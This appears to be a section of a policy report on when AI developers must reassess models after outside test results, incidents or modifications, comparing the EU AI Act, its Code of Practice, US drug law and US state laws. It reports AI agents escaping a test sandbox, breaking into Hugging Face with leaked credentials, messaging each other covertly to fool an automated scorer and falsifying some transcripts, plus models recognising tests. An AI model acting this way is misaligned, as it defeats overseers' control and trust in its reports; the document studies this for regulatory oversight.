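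A better test method can reveal abilities that earlier tests missed. Such a method is most relevant when users or attackers can set up the model the same way, as with the two settings in OpenAI's products. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where the model could run its own code. For one maze game, Astra built a route finder and then added programs for combat and moving guards. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, which makes them a poor comparison with the results of people who had no such tools. For a risk assessment, the joint performance may be what matters, because a criminal can give a model tools too. A method that requires changing the weights is much less relevant to a model available only through an API than to one with published weights.

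METR's rescoring is an example of a new analysis of old data, and at the extreme it raised the estimate more than twentyfold. Anyone with the records can check such an analysis, but outsiders often don't have them. Analysts might also choose a scoring method after seeing which one gives the most striking result. METR reduced this risk by publishing all three estimates and identifying its standard method. A new analysis should count most when there is a good reason for the new method apart from its result, and when it covers the tests on which the developer based its release decision.

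### Small samples and models that recognise tests

A developer could dismiss many outside results as too uncertain. For a test made up of n independent tasks, the approximate 95% confidence interval around a score p is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose an outside team tests Model M on 100 new hacking tasks of the same difficulty and the model solves 43%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 33% to 53%, which includes the developer's limit of 40%. At the same solve rate, the team would need about 1,050 tasks before the whole interval lay above 40%.

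If the duty began only at that point, outsiders would have to pay for a very large test before the developer had to do anything. A more sensible rule would require the developer to run the larger test itself once a credible result exceeded the limit. It would then have to reassess the model fully if its test confirmed the result, or if it could not show that the model was still below the limit.

Repeating an old test may not show whether a newly reported problem is real. METR found that Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR could become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. If researchers report that Model M deceives users and the developer reruns its original tests, a clean result is weak evidence against the report. The developer would learn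 more by reproducing the researchers' setup and searching records of real use for the same behaviour.

### "New safety information" in US drug law

The EU Code of Practice gives examples of evidence that can undermine a justification, but no general definition of new information. The same problem arises in US drug law, because a medicine can turn out to be more dangerous than it seemed at approval even though its formula has not changed.

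Section 355-1 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies*, defines "new safety information" by its source, its subject and when the authorities learned of it.

The information can come from a clinical trial, an adverse event report, a post-approval study, peer-reviewed biomedical literature or the official system for detecting risks in drugs on the market. The Secretary of Health and Human Services, acting through the FDA, can also accept other scientific data.

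The information must concern a serious risk or an unexpected serious risk of the drug, or the effectiveness of its risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, a set of measures the FDA can require for some drugs. Serious risks include death, hospitalisation, lasting incapacity and birth defects. A risk can count as unexpected even if the drug's labelling mentions a related problem, if the new risk is more severe, more specific or more common.

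A risk of the drug itself qualifies only if the Secretary has become aware of it since the approval, since the FDA required the strategy, or since the last assessment of that strategy. The definition expressly allows this awareness to come from "a new analysis of existing information", so rescoring old trial data can qualify if it reveals a serious risk.

Information that meets the definition doesn't automatically oblige the manufacturer to do anything. FDA's draft guidance *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025) describes the definition as broad but explains that the agency evaluates a safety signal before deciding whether to act. The agency generally intends to require labelling changes only for serious risks. The manufacturer has 30 days from the FDA's notification to propose a change or explain why none is necessary. If the FDA decides that a drug already on the market needs a risk strategy,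 the manufacturer normally has 120 days to propose one. Only officials at least as senior as those who can approve a drug may decide that a strategy is needed.

### What carries over to AI models

The definition covers new analyses, which would suit AI models well because developers keep large records of their tests, and a better way to detect cheating or deception could change what they find in those records. The dates in the definition would also work for AI models, since each new Model Report could become the baseline for later findings.

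Treating the effectiveness of safeguards as a separate subject would also be useful. If someone found a reliable way around Model M's filter for hacking requests, the risk would increase even though the model's abilities hadn't changed. The rule on more severe or more common risks would prevent a developer from dismissing a finding because the developer's original report had mentioned the problem. If that report recorded deception in 1% of tests and a new study found it in 15% under similar conditions, the risk would be much larger than first reported.

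The medical idea of harm fits AI less well. US law defines an adverse drug experience as an event associated with the use of a drug in humans. This includes overdose and abuse, but the risk always concerns an outcome for a patient. Regulators want AI developers to respond to a high score on hacking tasks before an attack harms anyone, so a definition for AI would have to include dangerous capabilities and tendencies as well as harm.

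ARC Prize, OpenAI and METR published their findings on their own websites, not in peer-reviewed literature. Under the drug definition, such findings would probably count only if the Secretary chose to accept them as other scientific data. An AI rule should give more weight to whether others can reproduce a result than to where it was published.

The largest difference is that the drug definition depends on what the Secretary has become aware of, while the Code of Practice depends on the provider's grounds and awareness. A separate procedure for "newly acquired information" applies when a drug manufacturer makes a discovery on its own and proposes a labelling change (FDA internal manual, 2019). The FDA also reviews a drug before it goes on sale, whereas the AI Office receives a Model Report but does not have to approve the model.

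A definition of new information for AI might therefore cover evidence about a severe risk from a model, or about how well its safeguards work, if the provider learned of that evidence, or should have, after its last assessment. Sources could include reproducible tests, incident reports, studies of real use and new analyses of existing data.

### How findings reach providers and the AI Office

The simplest route is for researchers to send their results to the provider. Doing so can start the Code's time limit for an updated Model Report. But Articles 90 to 92 of the AI Act, on alerts and investigations, do not give individual researchers the right to demand a reassessment or an answer.

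Researchers who work with a developer may also have less freedom to publish. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions or tone, and that both sides informally understood it as a check for confidential material. But METR acknowledges that OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In return, METR could see the model's raw reasoning, which helps detect cheating.

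In the EU, outside findings can also reach the AI Office through a scientific panel. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) reports that the European Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. Members must be independent of AI providers. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, an alert must include at least the provider's point of contact, the facts and reasons behind the alert, and any other information the panel considers relevant.

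Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), panel members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but a simple majority must approve it, which is 31 votes on a panel of 60. If at least three members ask, the chair may call a public hearing to gather evidence, where outside researchers could present their work. The panel can also ask for a formal information request to a provider if at least a third of its members agree, but the AI Office can refuse.

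If the panel issued an alert about Model M's deceptive behaviour, the Commission could use its investigatory powers after informing the AI Board, where the member states are represented. The alert would not itself oblige the developer to reassess the model. *Recital 163*, in the Act's preamble, describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations, but Article 90 states only that the Commission "may" act.

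One of those powers is to evaluate the model directly. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can do this after consulting the Board, either if a provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert. Before requesting access, the Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

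The detailed rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators' access can include the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure and the ability to change the system's state during a test, and it can equal that of the provider's own employees. The provider must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. An evaluator with this access could repeat Model M's hacking tests with retained reasoning and other tools instead of relying on the developer's harness.

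The Commission may appoint outside experts for the work. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. This protects against conflicts of interest, but it could make it harder to appoint evaluators who know the model from earlier work with its developer.

Under the same regulation, the Commission can reopen proceedings that it closed because it found no grounds for a fine. It can do so after "a significant change to the systemic risks" of the model, or if its decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. Because the first ground concerns a change in risks, a powerful new attack method might qualify even if the model's weights are unchanged. It is less clear whether a discovery about risks that existed all along counts as a change, unless the earlier information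 was incomplete or incorrect.

### New reasons to lift a designation

A provider may also want to use new information to reduce its duties. The Commission can designate a model as carrying systemic risk even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP, based on criteria such as its size and number of registered users. Under Article 52(5), the provider can ask the Commission to reassess that designation (European Commission, *Article 52*). The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision.

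If the Commission had designated a model partly because of its many users, a large and lasting fall in their number would be a plausible new reason. It is less clear whether a new analysis of old test data would count. The data existed before the designation, but the reason for interpreting them differently may have arisen afterwards. Unlike the drug definition, Article 52(5) does not mention new analyses. It could sensibly be read to include a substantially better analysis, but not a restatement of an argument the Commission has already considered.

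The provider must wait at least six months after the designation before requesting a reassessment, and another six months after an unsuccessful reassessment. The Commission has to take the request into account but does not have to reassess the model, however good the reasons are. Model M's developer cannot use Article 52(5), because the model got its status through the compute threshold, not a designation.

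The conditions are much stricter than those for an alert, which the panel can issue whenever it has reason to suspect a risk. The difference is defensible because overlooking a real risk may expose the public to serious harm, while lifting a designation too late means some months of unnecessary work for a provider.

### Ignorance and weak claims

A broad duty to act on new information could discourage developers from looking for it. OpenAI had good reason to find out why Sol scored so poorly on ARC-AGI-3, since a higher score makes the model look better. But a higher score on a hacking test can lead to more safeguards, more paperwork and a delayed release, so a developer has less reason to question a low one, even though the same two settings could have caused it.

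A duty that covers what a developer should have known reduces the incentive to avoid finding out, as does a separate duty to monitor the model. Regulators could also require developers to run risk tests with at least the settings they use in their own products. OpenAI recommends such settings to people who compare models. Outside tests also help, because others can test a model even if its developer chooses not to. These measures do not fully remove the incentive, because a developer can still decline to fund an expensive experiment whose result it would rather not know.

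The opposite concern is that developers would have to respond to many weak claims. Anyone with access to a model can produce an alarming transcript in an afternoon, whereas a clinical trial takes months or years. Even accurate figures can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Part of the apparent jump therefore came from the change of harness, though the difference between the models was still large.

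Drug regulation suggests that a broad definition can work if someone filters the claims before imposing burdensome duties. In 2015, the FDA estimated that manufacturers would file about 42 rebuttals of proposed safety labelling changes a year, each taking about six hours to prepare, or roughly 250 hours a year across the industry. But this figure leaves out the FDA's work sorting the signals, and a dispute about a label is much simpler than a new set of hacking tests.

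The scientific panel's majority vote similarly filters alerts to the AI Office. Claims sent straight to a developer are not independently filtered, so the developer has to sort them itself. It could set aside claims that lack the detail needed to reproduce them or do not concern a severe risk, then run a quick check on the rest.

Developers should also have to record why they rejected a credible claim, much as a drug manufacturer must explain why a label does not need to change. A few paragraphs would usually be enough. If the claim later proved correct, the AI Office could use the record to establish what the developer knew and when.

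## Incidents as grounds for reassessment

Developers can dispute how much an outside test result reveals about real use, but they have less room to dispute an incident, because the model has already caused harm or come close to it. Yet most rules on incidents require developers only to report what happened, not to revisit the assessment behind the model's release.

### What counts as an incident

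The European Commission's *Article 3* page contains the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
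- serious harm to property or the environment.

The harm must have happened, so near misses do not count. If an AI agent gained control of a power station but an operator shut it out before it caused harm, the event would not be a serious incident under this definition.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets deadlines in days for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains the rules for high-risk systems and expressly excludes incidents under Article 55.

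The Code of Practice gives its signatories fixed reporting deadlines for general-purpose models, including five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, a category that Article 3 of the Act does not mention. Samwald and colleagues specify that the Act's definitions prevail over any competing reading of the Code, so a signatory could argue that it need not report a breach that caused none of the harms listed in Article 3. But the Code names cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, and such a theft may not cause any of those harms at first.

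California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". These include unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control over a model, if either results in death or injury. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Even if no harm results, developers must report a model that deceives them to get round controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to elicit this and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, has a similar list and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

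| Rule | Harm required | Near misses | Deadline for the report | Reassessment after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | One of the harms in Article 3 | Not covered | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Risk assessment of the incident |
| AI Act, Article 55 (models with systemic risk) | One of the harms in Article 3 | Not covered | "Without undue delay" | No specific duty |
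| Code of Practice | The same harms, and probably serious cybersecurity breaches | No separate report, but grounds for reassessment | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Required if the safety justification is materially undermined |
| California's SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, except for deception of the developer | Only through the deception category | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No specific duty |
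| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California | Similar to California | 72 hours | No specific duty |

### From a report to a reassessment

Article 73 goes further than the other statutes. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider that has reported an incident must investigate it without delay, assess the risk of the incident and take corrective action. The provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could obscure the causes. But it does not have to repeat the conformity assessment of the whole system.

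Article 55 requires a provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks whether or not an incident occurs, but its duty to report incidents does not require a new assessment after one. A provider could file a complete report on time and leave its original risk assessment unchanged.

The Code connects the two duties more closely. It lists serious incidents and near misses as examples of grounds for updating a Model Report. While a serious incident remains unresolved, the signatory must send the authorities a further report at least every four weeks. The incident counts as resolved only when the signatory has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks, so resolving it requires at least some reassessment.

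The general condition for updating the report still applies after an incident, although the Code's example, read alone, would make every near miss a reason to update. An incident that the developer predicted may not undermine its justification. Suppose Model M's developer accepted the cyber risk because it estimated that criminals would cause about two serious breaches a year with the model's help. The first breach would be consistent with that estimate, but six in three months would far exceed it, and the developer would have to redo the assessment even if it had foreseen each kind of breach.

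### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It ran the tests in an environment designed to isolate the models from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. OpenAI explains in its technical report of 26 August that the agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, got round the isolation. They found login credentials that had leaked online and used them to break into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents obtained more credentials and a limited amount of private data from the intrusion.

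In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning on behalf of METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it, because many had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

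OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the behaviour to four patterns: cheating to gain a higher score, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. OpenAI searched its training records and found that probing of off-limits systems and the more serious forms of unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run behind the main model. The agents also achieved far more by pooling their work than any of them might have alone, which a baseline assessment that tests one agent at a time would not measure.

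The two investigations seem to disagree about how far the agents could falsify their own records. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements may be correct if they refer to different records. But a developer whose safety justification depends on reading transcripts would need to know which records an agent can alter.

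The outside investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. They did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies.

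### What OpenAI paused and what stayed on sale

An internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out most of the intrusion. Sol, which was already on sale, also took part. Its agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. These agents ran without the safeguards included in the version OpenAI offers customers.

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July it had shut down all known work on the internal model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. It later paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, while OpenAI used smaller training runs and tests to check its models' behaviour and its safeguards.

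The incident did not affect the availability of OpenAI's products, including Sol. But OpenAI did create a new test of how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's production software and instructions. This test is a partial reassessment, and its result supports the decision to leave Sol on sale. However, the technical report describes similar experiments with Codex as preliminary, and a company that builds its own product on Sol may not use the same software and instructions.

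### Whether any law required a new assessment

No statute clearly required OpenAI to reassess Sol because of the intrusion. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems and does not apply yet. Article 55 covers Sol, but its reporting duty applies only if the intrusion caused one of the harms in Article 3. The theft of credentials and private data might count as serious harm to property or as a breach of data protection obligations, but neither is obvious.

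If the models are large enough for SB 53 to apply, its deception category is the most relevant. The agents tried to deceive an automated scorer, and OpenAI could not easily rely on the exception for tests designed to elicit deception, because ExploitGym tests hacking. It is less clear that the agents were trying to subvert OpenAI's monitoring, or that their conduct showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. If the incident qualified, OpenAI had to report it by 4 August, 15 days after it linked its agents to the intrusion. Even then, the reporting duty would not have required a new assessment.

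The Code, which OpenAI has signed, provides a stronger basis. If the intrusion was not a serious incident, it was almost certainly a near miss, which Samwald and colleagues define as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. The agents had administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's computing clusters and could have done much more damage. Whether OpenAI owed an incident report therefore depends on the legal classification, but it had to consider updating Sol's Model Report either way.

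Whether OpenAI had to complete an update depends on why it originally accepted Sol's risks. If it accepted them because of the safeguards in its products, an incident that occurred without those safeguards is limited evidence against the decision. If it relied on Sol staying within the limits of its assigned tasks, or on hacking scores from agents working alone, the incident removes an important reason for the decision.

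### Incidents in testing and internal use

The Code largely prevents signatories from arguing that an incident during a test has no bearing on the model they sell. Their reporting duty covers the model's entire lifecycle, "use" includes the signatory's own use, and the versions that count as part of a model include advanced ones with few or no safeguards. Sol's missing safeguards therefore do not take the incident outside the Code, though they affect how much its behaviour in the test proves about Sol in use.

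It is less clear how the AI Act applies to the internal model, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI states in its August report that this model was never intended for release, but its first account described the more capable model as "pre-release", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). If OpenAI later sold the internal model, the intrusion would fall within its lifecycle and belong in its baseline assessment. Otherwise, the model that did most of the hacking will probably never have a Model Report.

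Another internal model regained administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems on 19 July. OpenAI says it belongs to the same family as Astra, which the company released in September, but stresses that the two had different post-training, the later training stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour. If the two share a pre-training run, there is a good argument under the Commission's guidelines that the incident involved an earlier version of Astra and not just a similar model.

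SB 53 avoids part of this problem because it defines a frontier model by training compute, not by release. An incident with an unreleased model can therefore be reportable in California but fall outside Article 55 in the EU.

### When awareness begins

Most of the deadlines run from the moment the developer becomes aware of an incident, and a large company can know something in one department long before the responsible managers hear of it. The Hugging Face case offers several possible dates:

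| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI or its staff knew |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the unauthorised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that someone or something had gained administrator access to an internal software service |
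| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents' activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the intrusion |

The Code gives a signatory five days to report a cybersecurity breach, starting when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. If the period started on 20 July, the report was due by 25 July. The earlier warnings cannot have started it, because the agents did not break into Hugging Face until 11 July.

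By 5 July, agents had reached the internet without permission and taken over an internal service. OpenAI might reasonably have treated this as a near miss, which could have started the duty to reassess. On that view, it had grounds to examine Sol and any similar model almost a week before the intrusion began. However, the Code refers to what "the Signatory" is aware of without specifying whose knowledge counts. OpenAI reports that its incident response leaders did not recognise the significance of the agents' communication in early July, although another team had seen some of it in May. If only the leaders' knowledge counts, poor internal communication postpones the duty. A company should not benefit from this, and the Code's requirement to track information about incidents suggests that staff who notice an incident should have a way to report it.

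In OpenAI's August technical report, some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while in its summary from the same month they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as missing several warning signs and failing to act on them. The word "should" would be an important admission under a rule based on what a developer should have known, but it would matter much less under a rule based on actual awareness.

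Late discovery can delay a report for months. In another case from the summer of 2026, a Medicare portal was accessed in June, the access was discovered in August, and the US government was notified on 10 September, at least 72 days after the access. If a 15-day deadline ran from discovery, the notice would have been on time only if the access was discovered on or after 26 August. A five-day or 72-hour deadline would have expired before 10 September even if the discovery came on the last day of August. These calculations show that a short deadline running from discovery does not reduce the delay before discovery, though they do not settle whether any of the rules covered the case.

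Article 73 reduces this delay in some cases, because the period can also start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The period may therefore start for a recruitment tool's provider when an employer notices the tool discriminating, so the provider has a strong reason to give customers a quick way to report problems.

### Incidents involving another company's model

Model M's developer does not have to report an incident caused by another developer's model, because the reporting duties in the Act, the Code and SB 53 concern a developer's own models or systems. Only the Code makes an incident caused by another developer's model a possible reason to reassess Model M, and only if the two models are "similar".

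Samwald and colleagues define a similar model as one that the signatory assumes, based on public or private information, to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. Developers publish little about their internal models, so a signatory can often claim that it doesn't know enough to make the comparison. OpenAI's internal model, for example, resembled Sol in scale, but OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for collaboration between agents, so its propensities may have been quite different.

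Even so, the Code requires a signatory to review sources such as media reports, research papers and incident databases for information about serious incidents. After OpenAI's August report, Model M's developer could search its own training records for the four patterns that OpenAI identified, and test whether several copies of Model M exploit a shared service to communicate. Finding the same patterns would be good evidence that the models are similar in the way that matters.

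METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If every developer had to fully reassess its models after each incident, safety teams would have little time for anything else. But with so many cases, a developer can't easily dismiss such behaviour as peculiar to a competitor. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with access to the models and their training data. These investigations would also help other developers, who need to know an incident's cause to judge whether it applies to their models.

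### How authorities responded

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The intrusion happened a few weeks before 2 August, when the European Commission gained its powers to enforce the EU's duties on general-purpose models.

The Commission then sent its first formal information requests in late August. The AI Office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about escapes from containment, including escapes that caused none of the harms in Article 3 and so fell outside the reporting duty in Article 55. Its questions also did not depend on either company's view of what counts as a serious incident.

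A request for information is not an order to reassess a model. The AI Office has no deadline for acting on an incident report about a general-purpose model. Once Article 73 applies, a market surveillance authority will have seven days to take appropriate measures after it receives a report about a high-risk system.

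## "Substantially modified" and "material" in US state laws

The US state laws that require developers to report incidents also impose duties when a developer modifies a model. Those duties depend on the words "substantially" and "material", which the laws on the largest models do not define. California's SB 53 came first, and New York and Illinois later adopted most of its wording.

### Three kinds of modification in California

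The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier models, which are broadly trained, adaptable models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Model M used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half that amount, so the law does not cover it. Suppose, however, that its successor used 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer then has to deal with three different rules on modification:

| Wording | What changes | What the developer must do |
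|---|---|---|
| "other material modifications" | An earlier model, through further training | Count the compute towards the 10^26 threshold |
| "a substantially modified version" | An existing frontier model | Publish a transparency report before or at the release of the new version |
| "a material modification" | The developer's safety framework | Publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days |

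The compute total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The word "other" suggests that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning always count, however small they are. This makes little difference, because a small training run hardly affects the total. Successive rounds also add up, which matters more. If Model M's developer trained it further in three rounds of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and Model M would become a frontier model. The developer therefore gains nothing by splitting the work into rounds, whereas the EU's one-third test for modifiers has no rule on adding rounds together.

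A customer that fine-tunes the successor with 5 × 10^21 FLOP is probably not a frontier developer, because that definition depends on how much computing power "the person has used", so the customer would not have to publish a transparency report. The original developer might have to publish one if it hosts the customer's version, because deploying includes making a model available to a third party for use. That duty would apply only if the fine-tuning "substantially modified" the model.

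New tools may count as a modification even if the weights stay the same. SB 53 defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system", so it separates models from systems less clearly than the EU AI Act does. A developer that sells the same model with a new web browser and agent scaffolding could be deploying a substantially modified version. If customers add those tools themselves, the developer has not deployed anything new and does not owe a report.

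### The developer's own definition

California mostly lets the largest developers decide what "substantially modified" means. A frontier developer must publish a safety framework if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The framework must describe how the developer decides when its models are "substantially modified enough" to require a new transparency report. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but they don't have to explain how they interpret the term, and the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

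A smaller developer's report can contain very little about risk. It covers details like the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and other steps it took under its framework.

SB 53 does not separately require a new risk assessment for a modified version. The developer must summarise the assessments it conducted under its framework, so if the framework requires none for modified versions, there may be nothing new to summarise. The duty to reassess therefore comes mainly from the developer's own framework, which California's attorney general can enforce against large developers by seeking penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

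Identical updates can therefore lead to different duties. Suppose two large developers release updates that use very little compute but raise their models' scores on hacking tests by 15 points. The first defines a substantial modification as a 10% increase in training compute, and the second defines it as a gain of 10 points on any test of dangerous capabilities. Under these definitions, only the second developer has to publish a new report. It has also taken on more legal risk, because a breach of its precise rule would be easy to prove.

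A developer can also change its definition. If the change is a material modification of the framework, the developer has 30 days to publish and justify it. The law does not expressly require publication before the new definition takes effect. On a literal reading, a developer could narrow its definition, release an update without a report the next day, and publish and justify the change four weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the published framework was still in force, and the developer would have to defend the timing publicly.

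A court could still reject the developer's definition, for example if it counted only a new pre-training run. The duty to publish a report comes from the statute, which courts must construe liberally to achieve its purposes. However, the statute contains no definition that the court could use instead.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this requirement does not cover "substantially modified".

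### Reviews and audits in New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), contains the same three rules on modification as SB 53. It is slightly stricter than SB 53 in requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer decides that a model is substantially modified.

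New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services that can issue rules to implement the law, so the office could define "substantially modified" without waiting for the legislature. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable general power.

Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or there is a "material change" to the information in the statement. That information consists of the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so a new head office might count as a material change. Developers would not have to file a new statement because a model gained a dangerous capability, unless the office adds questions about capabilities to its form.

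New York's original text came closer to a continuing duty to reassess. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) required developers to review their safety protocols every year to account for changes in their models' capabilities. Their testing procedures also had to address whether a model could become more dangerous through modification, more computing resources or combination with other software. A developer could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and one that discovered such a risk after release would have found it hard to justify keeping the model available. The amended law kept an annual review, but only of the framework, which the developer must update "as appropriate".

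In July 2026, Illinois adopted similar wording in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that the act does not define "substantial". The duty to publish a framework begins on 1 January 2028, but the subsection on transparency reports has no starting date of its own. Developers may therefore have to report substantial modifications before Illinois requires them to explain what they mean by the term.

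Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes as the act's most significant departure from the other two laws. New York considered third-party audits but left them out of its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

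From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an auditor with expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. It reports any material deviations from the requirements for frameworks and transparency reports. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report.

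An auditor with this access could discover that an update met the developer's own definition of a substantial modification but had no transparency report. Outsiders would rarely have the internal test results to show this. The audit can therefore help enforce a good trigger for reassessment, but it is a poor substitute for one. A developer whose definition is too narrow may still pass by following it. The auditor checks compliance and internal controls, and does not have to test the model. If a developer makes a dangerous change just after one audit, almost a year may pass before the next.

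All three states also require large developers to submit, every three months or on another schedule, summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries do not cover customers' use. The word "any" suggests that a developer with no new assessment has nothing to send, so the schedule does not guarantee a quarterly reassessment.

### From risk to use in Colorado

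In 2024, Colorado passed an act on AI systems that help make important decisions about people. It defined an "intentional and substantial modification" as a deliberate change that creates any new reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Organisations using a high-risk system would generally have had to complete a new impact assessment within 90 days after such a modification became available.

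Under that definition, the effect of a change mattered more than its size. Retraining a recruitment tool on a few hundred applications would have counted as a substantial modification if it created a foreseeable risk of ranking women lower, while a much larger update that added no such risk would not have counted. But a careful company would often have had to do part of the assessment to find out whether one was required. The definition also did not cover dangers other than discrimination.

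Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) reports that the original act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but Colorado's governor signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. The new act also drops the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. It covers automated decision-making technology that materially influences consequential decisions about consumers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) says it will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it.

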